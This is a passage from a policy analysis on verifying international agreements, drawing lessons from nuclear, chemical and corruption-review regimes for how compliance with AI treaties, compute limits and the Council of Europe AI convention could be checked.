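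The US withdrawal from the deal helps to separate the effect of inspection from that of the economic benefits. The United States left in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. The inspectors stayed, but Iran lost most of what it had bargained for. It began to exceed the limits in 2019, while inspectors measured each step. Inspection without the economic benefits did not keep Iran in compliance. The restored sanctions did not bring it back into compliance either, so pressure was not enough without a believable promise of relief.

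By June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. On 12 June the IAEA's board formally declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. Israel had been preparing its attack for months, so the vote did not cause it.

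Iran responded by suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Some of its officials accused the agency of helping the attackers, which the IAEA denied. Britain, France and Germany then used a procedure in the 2015 deal to bring back UN sanctions, which took effect in September 2025. The bombing had destroyed equipment, but it had also caused inspectors to lose track of the enriched uranium, the material that mattered most. Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites, but in November the IAEA still could not verify where the uranium was.

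### The INF Treaty dispute

The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as the parties had agreed in 1987. The United States therefore relied on its own intelligence when it accused Russia in 2014 of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. It said the tests had begun in the late 2000s. This delay fits a complaint by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, that the United States is slow to act on others' violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Officials may also have needed time to be sure that Russia had violated the treaty.

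At first the United States did not name the missile, to protect its sources. Russia denied the charge and made accusations of its own. When the Americans identified the missile as the 9M729, Russia said its range was just under 500 kilometres. A joint commission let the two sides argue but had no power to decide who was right.

The Americans then tried threats. In 2017 they imposed sanctions on companies involved in the missile and began research on one of their own. The following year, they threatened to leave the treaty. Russia displayed the missile to foreign journalists and diplomats but did not destroy it, and the treaty ended in August 2019. Losing the treaty was a weak threat to Russia, and perhaps no threat at all, because Russian leaders had complained for years that China and other neighbours could build such missiles while Russia could not.

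### Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty restrained its members

These well-known disputes are a poor guide to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a whole, because countries that comply get little attention. North Korea is the only state to have withdrawn. No country has built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* But most members may never have wanted nuclear weapons, so the treaty may not be the reason.

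A companion article, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, explains why researchers struggle to tell these members apart from those the treaty restrains. Some governments want a bomb but join under pressure from allies. Others inherit the treaty from their predecessors and would reveal their plans by leaving. All have a reason to claim that they never wanted a bomb. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

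Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this problem in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to join the treaty in a given year, based on its characteristics, then matched members with similar non-members. The members had an estimated 1.14 per cent chance per year of pursuing nuclear weapons, compared with 6.65 per cent for non-members. If those chances stayed constant, about 11 per cent of members and 50 per cent of non-members would pursue nuclear weapons within ten years.

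Governments hide their nuclear ambitions, so matching cannot fully account for them. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. But nuclear programmes are few and secret, so a discovery about when one began could change the estimates.

Even if the treaty caused the whole difference, inspection does not account for all of it. Members also get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and those that cheat risk sanctions or attack. The study measures membership, so it does not separate the effect of inspection from the effects of these benefits and threats.

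### When inspection reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why governments often refuse extensive inspection even if it could deter cheating. Inspectors who can go anywhere will catch more cheating, but they may also learn how to attack the country they are visiting.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may secretly arm while another watches for this and can respond by attacking or building up its own arms. An agreement requires a chance of detection high enough to deter the first state from cheating, but inspection must not reveal so much that the second state would rather attack than keep the agreement.

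Suppose the first state will comply if the chance of detection is at least 50 per cent, and the second will keep an agreement if it values attacking at less than 10. This table uses invented numbers to show how the conditions interact.

| Access for inspectors | Chance of detecting cheating | Value of an attack to the inspecting state |
|---|---|---|
| None, satellites only | 30% | 6 |
| Declared factories | 60% | 8 |
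| Any site at any time | 95% | 12 |

Only access to declared factories meets both conditions. If the first state could build its weapon faster, the required chance of detection might rise to 80 per cent, and then none of the three arrangements would work, even if both states wanted an agreement.

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed only whether a state was cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. The inspecting state would know about any cheating immediately and could respond as it would have without an agreement. Neither side would lose anything militarily, and both would save the cost of an arms race.

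The conflict between inspection and secrecy is worst where a weapon is small, easy to hide, similar to civilian goods or located near other secrets. After the First World War, the great powers limited their largest warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could easily spot a battleship under construction. They never agreed on limits for aircraft and armies. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so the limits would have required inspectors, and Britain did not want its allies to discover how few weapons it had. AI data centres would probably be closer to aircraft than to warships, because they can hold commercial and military secrets on the same machines.

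Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, who wanted to search the presidential palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and question the security office that had hidden the programmes. The same office protected Saddam from assassination, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. American intelligence officers had reportedly joined the inspection teams and used visits to contact plotters. Saddam therefore had good reason to keep inspectors out even if he had no weapons to hide, but American leaders took his resistance as proof that he had weapons.

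In late 2002 Iraq readmitted inspectors, who carried out hundreds of visits, including to palaces, without finding evidence that the weapons programmes had resumed. The United States still invaded in 2003, which casts doubt on Coe and Vaynman's conclusion that full inspections would have prevented the war. More time might have made the inspections more convincing, but they could reassure the other government only if it was willing to believe the results.

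In the INF negotiations, the Americans first proposed inspections at any site at any time, then realised that they could not allow Soviet inspectors into their most sensitive factories. They settled for permanent inspection of one missile factory in each country, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were more worried about embarrassment than about real military secrets. Trust in the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, probably helped too. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that domestic political change can lead rivals that expect deception to risk an agreement with intensive inspection.

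An international inspectorate could keep what it learns to itself and report only whether a state complies. But the state would have to trust that no rival had placed spies among the inspectors, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq. The 2015 deal with Iran reduced this risk by closely monitoring reactors and centrifuge plants but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics called this a loophole. Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran might have rejected any deal without it.

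### Reassurance and threats

The IAEA describes its work as an independent audit that reduces distrust, and notes that distrust could itself lead a state to consider nuclear weapons, as in the assurance game. It also describes its work as a deterrent, because a state that cheats risks early detection.

Argentina and Brazil come closest to showing that reassurance can work without a threat. Each had a nuclear programme that worried the other. In 1991 they set up a joint agency in which Brazilian inspectors check Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones. Neither country has built a bomb. Elected governments had already replaced military rulers in both countries and begun to cooperate, so the wish to stop came before the inspections. The inspections gave each government evidence to show its own sceptics that the other had stopped too.

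The INF Treaty is a more mixed case. Inspectors gave both sides the confidence to destroy their missiles, but each side also knew that if it cheated, the other could build more. This threat mattered especially to the Soviet Union, because American missiles in West Germany could reach its territory within minutes. Each side relied on inspection to decide whether to carry out its threat to build more missiles.

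Inspectors may matter less once two rivals can monitor each other in other ways. In 2023 Russia, which had already stopped inspections, suspended its participation in New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Both countries said they would respect its numerical limits. Satellites could count missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside each missile, so neither side could be sure the other was staying within the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026.

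Inspection alone did not stop governments that wanted a weapon. Syria had refused for years to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened to bomb the Syrian government, which it held responsible. Syria joined within weeks and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons under inspectors' supervision. The speed of the change is strong evidence that the threat caused it, although pressure from Syria's ally Russia also helped.

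But Syria had not declared everything. Investigators later found that its forces had used chemical weapons again, and in 2021 the OPCW's members suspended its voting rights. Russia used its position on the Security Council to shield Syria from stronger measures, as Wasil describes. Inspectors were as able to find evidence after 2013 as before, but Syria had less reason to fear the consequences. The United States and China also have vetoes on the Council, so either could block UN sanctions if inspectors caught it breaking an AI treaty.

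## What a review body could check about AI

Someone has to detect a breach before sanctions can be proposed or vetoed, and some breaches of an AI treaty would be much easier to detect than others. For example, anyone can see that a country has not passed a law, but a developer may not know that thieves have copied its model.

### Evidence of a breach

| Duty | What would show a breach | Who holds the evidence | When it would appear |
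|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a law | The statute book | Everyone | At the deadline |
| Assess the risks of public agencies' AI systems | Missing or poor assessments, or systems left off the list | Government agencies | Within months, or when someone harmed complains |
| Test a model before release | Test records and the model itself | The developer | Before release if testers have access, otherwise perhaps only after an accident |
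| Secure a model against theft | Security records and the results of trial break-ins | The developer | At an inspection, or possibly never |
| Stay below a limit on training compute | Records of chips, power and workloads | Developers and data centre operators | During training if someone is monitoring it, otherwise perhaps after release |

A committee can read a law for itself. To judge a government's risk assessments, it also needs a full list of the systems in use, because assessments of some systems don't show whether the government failed to assess any others.

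Private companies usually hold the evidence on testing, security and compute, so a government's self-report often repeats what a company told the government. If a treaty required developers to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the regulator might receive a document stating that the model had passed. The document alone could not show that the developer ran the test properly or released the same version it had tested.

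A tester with access to the model could check both, and some governments already employ such testers. The Foreign Office told Parliament in December 2026 that Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most capable models before release. The institute's results would make a British self-report on testing much more credible, at least for developers that cooperate with it.

Security is harder to judge by results, because a year without a known theft could mean either that the precautions worked or that nobody noticed a theft. Reviewers would have to examine the precautions directly, for instance by hiring specialists to attempt a break-in.

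### Accounting for chips and their work

Training a leading model leaves more traces because it occupies thousands of specialised chips for months. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must confirm both that developers used their declared chips as they said and that nobody has a large undeclared stock. Nuclear inspectors have the same two tasks with plutonium.

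*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method for checking declared chips called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of how its chips are used, and inspectors check whether the unaccounted-for time is enough for a banned training run. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm how the operator used 7 million of them, 200,000 remain, which is far too few for a run that needs 3 million. But two such data centres would leave 4.8 million chip-hours unexplained over a year, so inspectors would have to add up the gaps across sites and months.

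Inspectors could confirm an entry in the register by repeating part of the training. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. An inspector could pick an interval at random, start from the copy saved at its beginning, repeat the declared training and see whether the result matches the copy saved at its end. If a run had 1,000 intervals and the entries for 100 of them were false, an inspector who checked 22 would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry, using roughly 2 per cent of the computing needed for the original run.

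To do this, inspectors need the developer's model, code and data, which a rival would want to steal. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose repeating the work in a data centre that both sides trust to keep them secret, which they call "a tall order".

Secure chips might solve a similar problem in testing. Some chips have a protected area that runs only code both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's secrets. One government could test another's model there and confirm that it was the version in use. Scher and Thiergart expected basic forms of this to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-funded state.

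Inspectors could also make some chips unsuitable for large training runs. Chips training a model together must exchange far more data than chips answering users' questions. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. The owner could still sell the model's services, and inspectors would not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access and monitoring.

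To find undeclared chips, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for hidden data centres, because few companies make the chips and a developer can train one model across several sites. Inspectors would count the chips, then use cameras or secure chips to check that none had moved.

### Which checks are ready

The main proposals differ in how much work they still need.

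| Check | What it could reveal | Readiness, by the two papers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | How many chips are there and whether any leave | Possible at once if states allow access |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know about a breach | Ready to set up |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of the work | Fairly simple, with precedents |
| National intelligence | Undeclared chips or projects | Has precedents, and a state may be able to act alone |
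| Secure devices beside chips or on the cables between them | Whether chips are doing the declared work | One version could take under two years to design and test, while others need more research |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether activity adds up to the declared total | Has unsolved technical problems |
| Security features inside chips | A record of what each chip did | Some versions are common, but insecure chips may need replacing |

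Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they studied needed years of research. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been tested under pressure. They could outline a plausible solution to every difficulty they identified, but an outline falls well short of a working device that two hostile governments would trust.

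The papers also disagree about whistleblower programmes and interviews. Scher and Thiergart think they are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a breach, how loyal those people are and how well they lie. The size of the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret until scientists defected, which supports the more cautious view.

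Scher and Thiergart believe that countries could verify many AI agreements soon, since inspectors inside a data centre can often make up for missing technology. They assume that governments strongly want an agreement. But rivals tend to refuse access to inspectors, as Coe and Vaynman showed for other weapons. Engineers have yet to finish most of the devices that would reveal less than inspections do, so an early treaty would have to rely on the more intrusive checks.

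Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets, slow innovation or concentrate power. A device that can check a chip might also be able to switch it off. They suggest leaving small computing projects alone and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### Why compute is visible but unstable

Outsiders can already estimate the size of the largest data centres without anyone's permission. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November 2026, with computing hardware that can draw about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 is second with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene is third with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

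Epoch AI finds data centres through satellite images, building permits and company announcements. If it knows the number and type of chips at a site, it estimates the site's power by multiplying the number of chips by the power each one needs. Otherwise it may estimate power from the cooling equipment visible outside. About 80 per cent of the time, its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for New Carlisle means between roughly 740 and 1,450 megawatts.

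The method works in China too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI lowered its figure for Horinger in November from the equivalent of 89,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 81,000 (*AI data centers updates*, 2026). An error of that size could matter to a government deciding whether a rival had gone slightly over a limit, though it would hardly matter to one asking only whether the rival has a huge data centre.

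These estimates cover a site's capacity. They do not show how much of it the owner uses, or whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. Epoch AI also finds it harder to spot sites below 100 megawatts. Inspectors can use satellite images to decide where to go, but they need records or access to find out what the chips are doing.

A fixed limit on compute would also become harder to police as computing power grew. Epoch AI reports that the record computing capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the record would rise nearly elevenfold in two years. A site with a tenth of the new record capacity could then do what only the largest site could do at the start, so inspectors would have many more sites to watch.

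Developers learn to get more from the same compute. If the amount needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that required four times the legal limit today would fit within it in two years. A country could then follow the rule and still build the model that the treaty was meant to prevent. Baker and colleagues make the related point that verifying compliance with a technical limit does not show whether the limit addresses the danger.

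METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in 2026 that progress at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had roughly doubled in speed. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR could confidently rule out growth in training compute as the reason. It thought the main cause was probably the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. An inspector who watched only the company's training compute would have had little warning of the speedup.

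### A confidential review inside a company

METR could study the cause because Anthropic gave it access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

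The review tested a self-report that Anthropic had published in August. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public statement was consistent with that number, but few readers would have guessed from it that the figure was so close to 2.

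METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration of R&D. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models in use that July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A committee that had only the public report could not have checked whether it understated the acceleration.

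The public still saw little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and report the removals. But it noted that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

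A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full report, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. In the company's letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that withholding the material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne argued that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material but not a reason to keep it from the committee, and asked for a confidential copy within a week.

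Some confidential reviews hide less. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed the risk of AI agents acting without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from omissions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle when reviewers study how a company makes progress, since that is what its competitors would most like to know.

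The terms for removing information can also change. Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian news report (2026) describes the arrangement Anthropic announced in October, under which the company could remove only information in narrow categories set in advance, and METR could say publicly whether it thought a removal was justified. For its November assessment, METR stated that Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. A treaty would have to settle such terms before a review began, when nobody knew which findings would be embarrassing.

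METR's work is good evidence that outsiders can learn much more from private records than from a published report. It is weaker evidence of what they could learn from a state with something to hide, because Anthropic invited the reviewers and supplied their data. Two rival powers would probably want their own experts on the team, since neither would trust a summary of evidence that only the other side's experts had seen.

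### Nuclear tools that could transfer

A treaty body could borrow some of the IAEA's methods, although many of them depend on measuring nuclear material. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the agency's tools, three of them in detail.

A database of public information is the easiest tool to copy. The IAEA's software gathers news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and labels them by country and subject. Analysts then correct the labels and discard irrelevant items. Researchers could build a similar database about AI without asking any government or company, and Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres already provides part of it.

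Krawec rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible. States can send the IAEA more than their agreements require, such as extra trade data or more frequent reports. AI developers already publish descriptions of their models' abilities and risks. They could also report accidents, known misuse and the results of outside audits, though a company can stop when reporting becomes awkward.

The third tool, a complete inventory, is the least feasible for now. Data centres could list their chips and other hardware in confidence, as nuclear plants list their material, but no international body has the power to demand this. Krawec's ratings measure how easily someone could start using a tool, not how many violations it would detect. The inventory would be the most useful of the three for enforcing a compute limit, because inspectors could check a random sample.

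Krawec attributes much of the IAEA's success to comparing information from different sources. The same method should work for AI. If a government declared 20,000 chips at a site whose cooling equipment suggested 60,000, inspectors would have a good reason to visit, even though neither figure proved a breach.

### Where self-reports are enough

A government's own report is enough to show that it has passed a law or set up an agency, because anyone can check. Self-reports can also work for a duty to assess public agencies' AI systems, since cheating on that duty brings little advantage over rivals. They work there only if the government publishes a list of those systems and outside groups can challenge it.

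Duties to test and secure models need outside checks wherever an error could be dangerous. Instead of repeating every test, the committee could accept results from a national institute that had examined the model itself, and send its own experts to a sample of developers. It would also need someone to inspect security protections, because governments and developers cannot report thefts they have not noticed.

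A limit on training compute needs verification from the start, because a government that secretly broke it would also file a false report, and could still gain from cheating if it were caught late. Self-reports would still give inspectors a list of chips and workloads to check. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could make refusing to cooperate itself a breach. Inspectors who found a locked door or an undeclared rack of chips could then report a violation without proving what the chips had trained.

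## Follow-up for duties to report on and manage AI risks

Governments can report on their own compliance with most duties in the Council of Europe's AI convention, provided outsiders can challenge the reports. The drafters settled few details of the follow-up. Governments that join will have a year after the convention enters into force to write the rules, so they can still choose strong or weak review.

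### What the convention requires

The convention requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from an AI system's design to its retirement. Most of the articles state broad principles such as transparency, equality and privacy. The more concrete duties concern people whom an AI system affects. If a system could significantly affect human rights, the government must make sure someone documents how it works and how agencies use it. People must get enough information to contest a decision, and must be able to complain to an authority.

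Article 16 requires each government to have measures to identify, assess, prevent, reduce and keep monitoring the risks of AI systems. These measures must require testing before first use "where appropriate". Governments must also consider whether to ban uses they think incompatible with human rights, but they do not have to ban any.

If a welfare agency buys software that flags suspected fraud, the government must have a procedure for assessing how often the software might accuse honest people, and a claimant who loses a payment must be able to find out enough to appeal. But the convention does not set an acceptable error rate or specify who should test the software.

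The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), published with the treaty, confirms that existing laws may be enough and that non-binding guidance can count as a measure. With such loose wording, reviewers would rarely be able to prove a breach. The governments that join can tighten it by recommending how to interpret the treaty. They might recommend that tests of welfare software compare error rates for different groups of claimants. The recommendation would not be legally binding, but it would give reviewers something specific to check.

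### Private companies and exempt activities

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a government must "address risks and impacts" either by applying the convention's principles to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it will do. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway and the European Union chose the first option and Ukraine chose the second.

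The explanatory report accepts voluntary measures under the second option, so a government might satisfy this duty without a law, for example with a code of conduct that companies sign. The drafters expected governments that chose this option to develop their approach over time. Reviewers could compare each declaration with what the government later did.

The convention does not cover national defence. A government also need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", although other international law still covers those activities. The convention also exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with people's rights. A company could therefore spend months training a powerful model before the convention applied to it. Once released, the model would in principle have to comply, including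 in its design.

Campaign groups objected to the security exemption during the negotiations. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) records that in 2023 they asked governments either to leave national security out or to allow only restrictions that were necessary, proportionate and clearly set out in law. By then the negotiators had excluded these groups from the drafting group.

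The explanatory report narrows the exemption somewhat. The convention still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers the civilian uses of systems that also have security uses. But each government initially decides what counts as national security, and the convention gives other governments no power to inspect a system that a government has exempted.

### The follow-up clauses

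A Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, will oversee the convention. It can identify problems, make recommendations and hold public hearings. It has no fixed meeting schedule. The Council of Europe's Secretary General calls a meeting when one seems necessary, and must call one if most parties or the Committee of Ministers ask for it. The Committee is the Council's main decision-making body.

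Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining "and then periodically thereafter". The convention does not specify how often later reports are due, who will examine them or what happens when one is late. It also does not create an independent expert committee, although the Conference can propose to the Committee of Ministers ways of bringing in experts.

Each party must also have at least one national body to oversee compliance. This body must work "independently and impartially" and have the powers, expertise and resources it needs. It could be more useful than the Conference because it works in the country all year and may be able to demand documents from agencies. But the explanatory report allows a government to place the body inside a department, so reviewers should ask about the body's budget and whether it has ever ruled against a minister.

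If two parties disagree about the convention, they must negotiate or use "any other peaceful means of their choice". They can ask the Conference to help, but the convention does not let either take the other to court. Governments will probably rarely use this clause, because they lose little when another country's welfare software mistreats that country's citizens.

### When the rules could take effect

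The Dutch database's October 2026 list shows that the United Kingdom and Norway have signed the convention but not ratified it, and France is not on the list. Some websites have nevertheless reported that the convention is already in force. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) wrongly stated that it would take effect on 1 November 2025 after ratification by countries including the United Kingdom, France and Norway.

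The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) names the European Union, which ratified on 15 May, as the first of the 21 signatories to become a party. The convention needs four more ratifications and will enter into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait following the last of them. It cannot be in force in December 2026, because even if all four had ratified the day after the October list, the earliest date would have been 1 February 2027.

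If the fourth of these ratifications arrived on 15 December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027. The Conference would have until April 2028 to adopt its rules, and the first reports would be due by April 2029. Agencies will probably have replaced many of today's AI systems by then.

The United States has signed the convention but has not ratified it. China did not take part in the negotiations. It could join only after the convention enters into force, and only if every existing party agreed to invite it.

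### How the Council of Europe reviews corruption

The Group of States against Corruption (GRECO), which the Council of Europe set up in 1999, shows that persistent review can lead states to act on recommendations, though it can take years. Its members evaluate one another, make recommendations, and later check what each government has done. By the end of 2025, states had fully or partly carried out 69.6 per cent of its recommendations on central governments, up from 63 per cent a year earlier, according to the Council of Europe. The figure was 77.2 per cent for law enforcement agencies, and almost 90 per cent in an earlier round on members of parliament, judges and prosecutors.

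These totals count both finished and partial reforms. The table compares three countries in the evaluation round on central governments and law enforcement. Its figures come from a British government notice, *GRECO UK 5th round addendum to the second compliance report*, the Council of Europe's *New GRECO report on Romania's progress in anti-corruption measures for central government*, and the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Group of States against Corruption (GRECO): released the 2025 General Activity Report*.

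| Country | Recommendations | Fully carried out | Partly carried out | Not carried out | Fully or partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 12 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 92% |
| Romania | 26 | 2 | 22 | 2 | 92% |
| Italy | 19 | 1 | 13 | 5 | 74% |

A combined percentage can hide unfinished work. The United Kingdom and Romania have the same combined score, but the United Kingdom had completed two-thirds of its reforms and Romania only 8 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair to Romania, because GRECO evaluated it in 2023, six years after the United Kingdom.

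The figures also do not show how many of these reforms governments would have made anyway. In the earlier round, states had left undone 15.5 per cent of the recommendations on members of parliament, compared with 5.7 per cent of those on prosecutors. Legislators may be slower to accept rules that restrict themselves. An AI committee might similarly find a ministry more willing to regulate companies than to restrict its own software.

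GRECO's procedure is also slow. Most cases from the earlier round have lasted 9 to 13 years, according to the Padova centre. GRECO can put more pressure on a government by writing to it, sending a high-level mission and finally declaring publicly that the government has not complied.

GRECO first made such a declaration in March 2019, against Belarus. Of the 24 recommendations it had made in 2012, 20 were still outstanding (eucrim's *GRECO*). Belarus had not replied in time when GRECO asked to send a mission. It had also never allowed GRECO to publish a report on it, so GRECO had spent seven years trying to influence Belarus without being able to show the public there what it had found. Belarus later withdrew from the Council's corruption treaties and left GRECO in May 2024 (Council of Europe's *Belarus*).

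### How it reviews violence against women

The Istanbul Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on violence against women, divides monitoring between experts and governments. Fifteen independent experts, known as GREVIO, visit countries and publish reports. A committee of governments then makes recommendations based on these reports and checks whether states have followed them. GREVIO had published 52 country reports by March 2026 (Gurmai, 2026, *Promoting the Istanbul Convention and improving its implementation*). Governments must send GREVIO's findings to their national parliaments, which gives legislators a chance to question ministers.

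GREVIO's experts write more frankly than the governments do. GREVIO grades its proposals by urgency, from "urges" through "strongly encourages" and "encourages" down to "invites". The Council of Europe's *Framework for supervising the implementation of the recommendations addressed to state parties* (2021) contains a template for the governments' conclusions. The template begins by welcoming a country's progress, then uses only "encourages" and "invites", GREVIO's two weakest verbs. It has no place for a score or a finding that a country has failed, so GREVIO has no equivalent of GRECO's percentages.

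The same document limits each check to ten areas and uses a standard form, which makes the work manageable. It also requires the government's answers and anything campaign groups send in to be published. The timetable is much less suitable for AI. Austria and Denmark received their recommendations in January 2018, the committee was due to adopt conclusions in December 2021, and their next reports were due two years after that.

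Denmark shows some signs of progress. According to FinChannel, GREVIO's later report noted that the country had criminalised stalking and psychological violence, adopted a consent-based definition of sexual violence, and substantially increased funding since the first evaluation. Danish campaigners and politicians might have achieved these changes without GREVIO. Turkey, the first country to ratify the convention, withdrew from it in 2021.

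GREVIO's review of the European Union is a direct precedent for AI. The Union joined the Istanbul Convention in 2023 and sent GREVIO its first report in November 2025. GREVIO expects to adopt its findings in 2027, according to the Council of Europe's *GREVIO receives the report by the European Union*. The Union has therefore already accepted review by independent experts from the Council of Europe, and would find it hard to argue that AI must be different.

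### Voluntary reporting through the G7 and the UN

Two other arrangements collect information about AI, but neither reviews countries. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for the G7. AI developers answer a questionnaire about how they apply the G7's voluntary code of conduct, including how they assess risks, protect their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took part in the first round.

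The framework collects information from the companies that hold it, and its common questions make their answers easier to compare. But companies can decline to take part, and the OECD does not inspect their models to check the answers. METR's work at Anthropic showed how much a published statement can leave out. A treaty committee could still use the questionnaires to decide what to ask a government about its companies.

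The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance in August 2025, both limited to non-military AI. The panel's 40 experts summarise research in an annual report without prescribing policies. Governments and other groups discuss AI at the dialogue, which is planned to meet first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027. The panel could tell a treaty committee about new risks that the committee's questions should cover, and the dialogue includes countries outside the Council of Europe's convention. However, neither can ask a particular government why it has not, for example, assessed its welfare software.

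### Rules the Conference could adopt

The Conference could fill many of the convention's gaps through its rules of procedure, which the explanatory report says must make the follow-up effective. This would avoid amending the treaty, which every party would have to accept. The Conference must adopt the rules by consensus, so a single government could block them. Agreement should be easiest at the start, when there may be only five parties. States that joined later would then enter an existing system. Bernauer and colleagues' study of environmental treaties suggests that strict review need not keep them away.

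The most important rule would create a small committee of perhaps seven experts, at least three of whom can test software. Participants in Carraro's survey thought expert committees described countries more accurately than other governments did. Governments can weaken experts' findings, as GREVIO shows, so the experts should publish their report before the Conference discusses it. The committee would need money, which the Conference would probably have to request from the Committee of Ministers.

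The country under review should not be able to vote on its own findings. This matters especially for the European Union, which has planned for the possibility of holding 27 votes in the Conference, one for each member state (EU Monitor). If all 20 other signatories joined with one vote each, the Union could outvote all of them combined.

Reports after the first should have fixed deadlines. A two-year cycle would mean two or three reviews a year with five parties, and ten or eleven with 21. Between reports, governments could send a short annual update listing new AI systems and any they had stopped using. A government that misses a deadline should have to explain why at a meeting on a set date. The ozone committee's invitations to similar meetings prompted some governments to send missing data. A short standard form like GREVIO's would help prevent delays like those that have built up under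 the Paris Agreement.

If a government still sends nothing, the committee should review it without a report. Otherwise a country could avoid review by staying silent, as the United States did by staying away from the UN's peer review. The committee would have to rely on the national oversight body, court cases and outside groups.

Those groups should be able to send evidence at any time, and the committee should publish it unless this would endanger someone. In the human rights reviews, change came mostly where groups like these took up a committee's findings. The form should require a public list of every AI system that helps an agency make decisions about people, so that these groups can check for omissions. The convention requires only that authorised bodies get this information, with wider disclosure "where appropriate".

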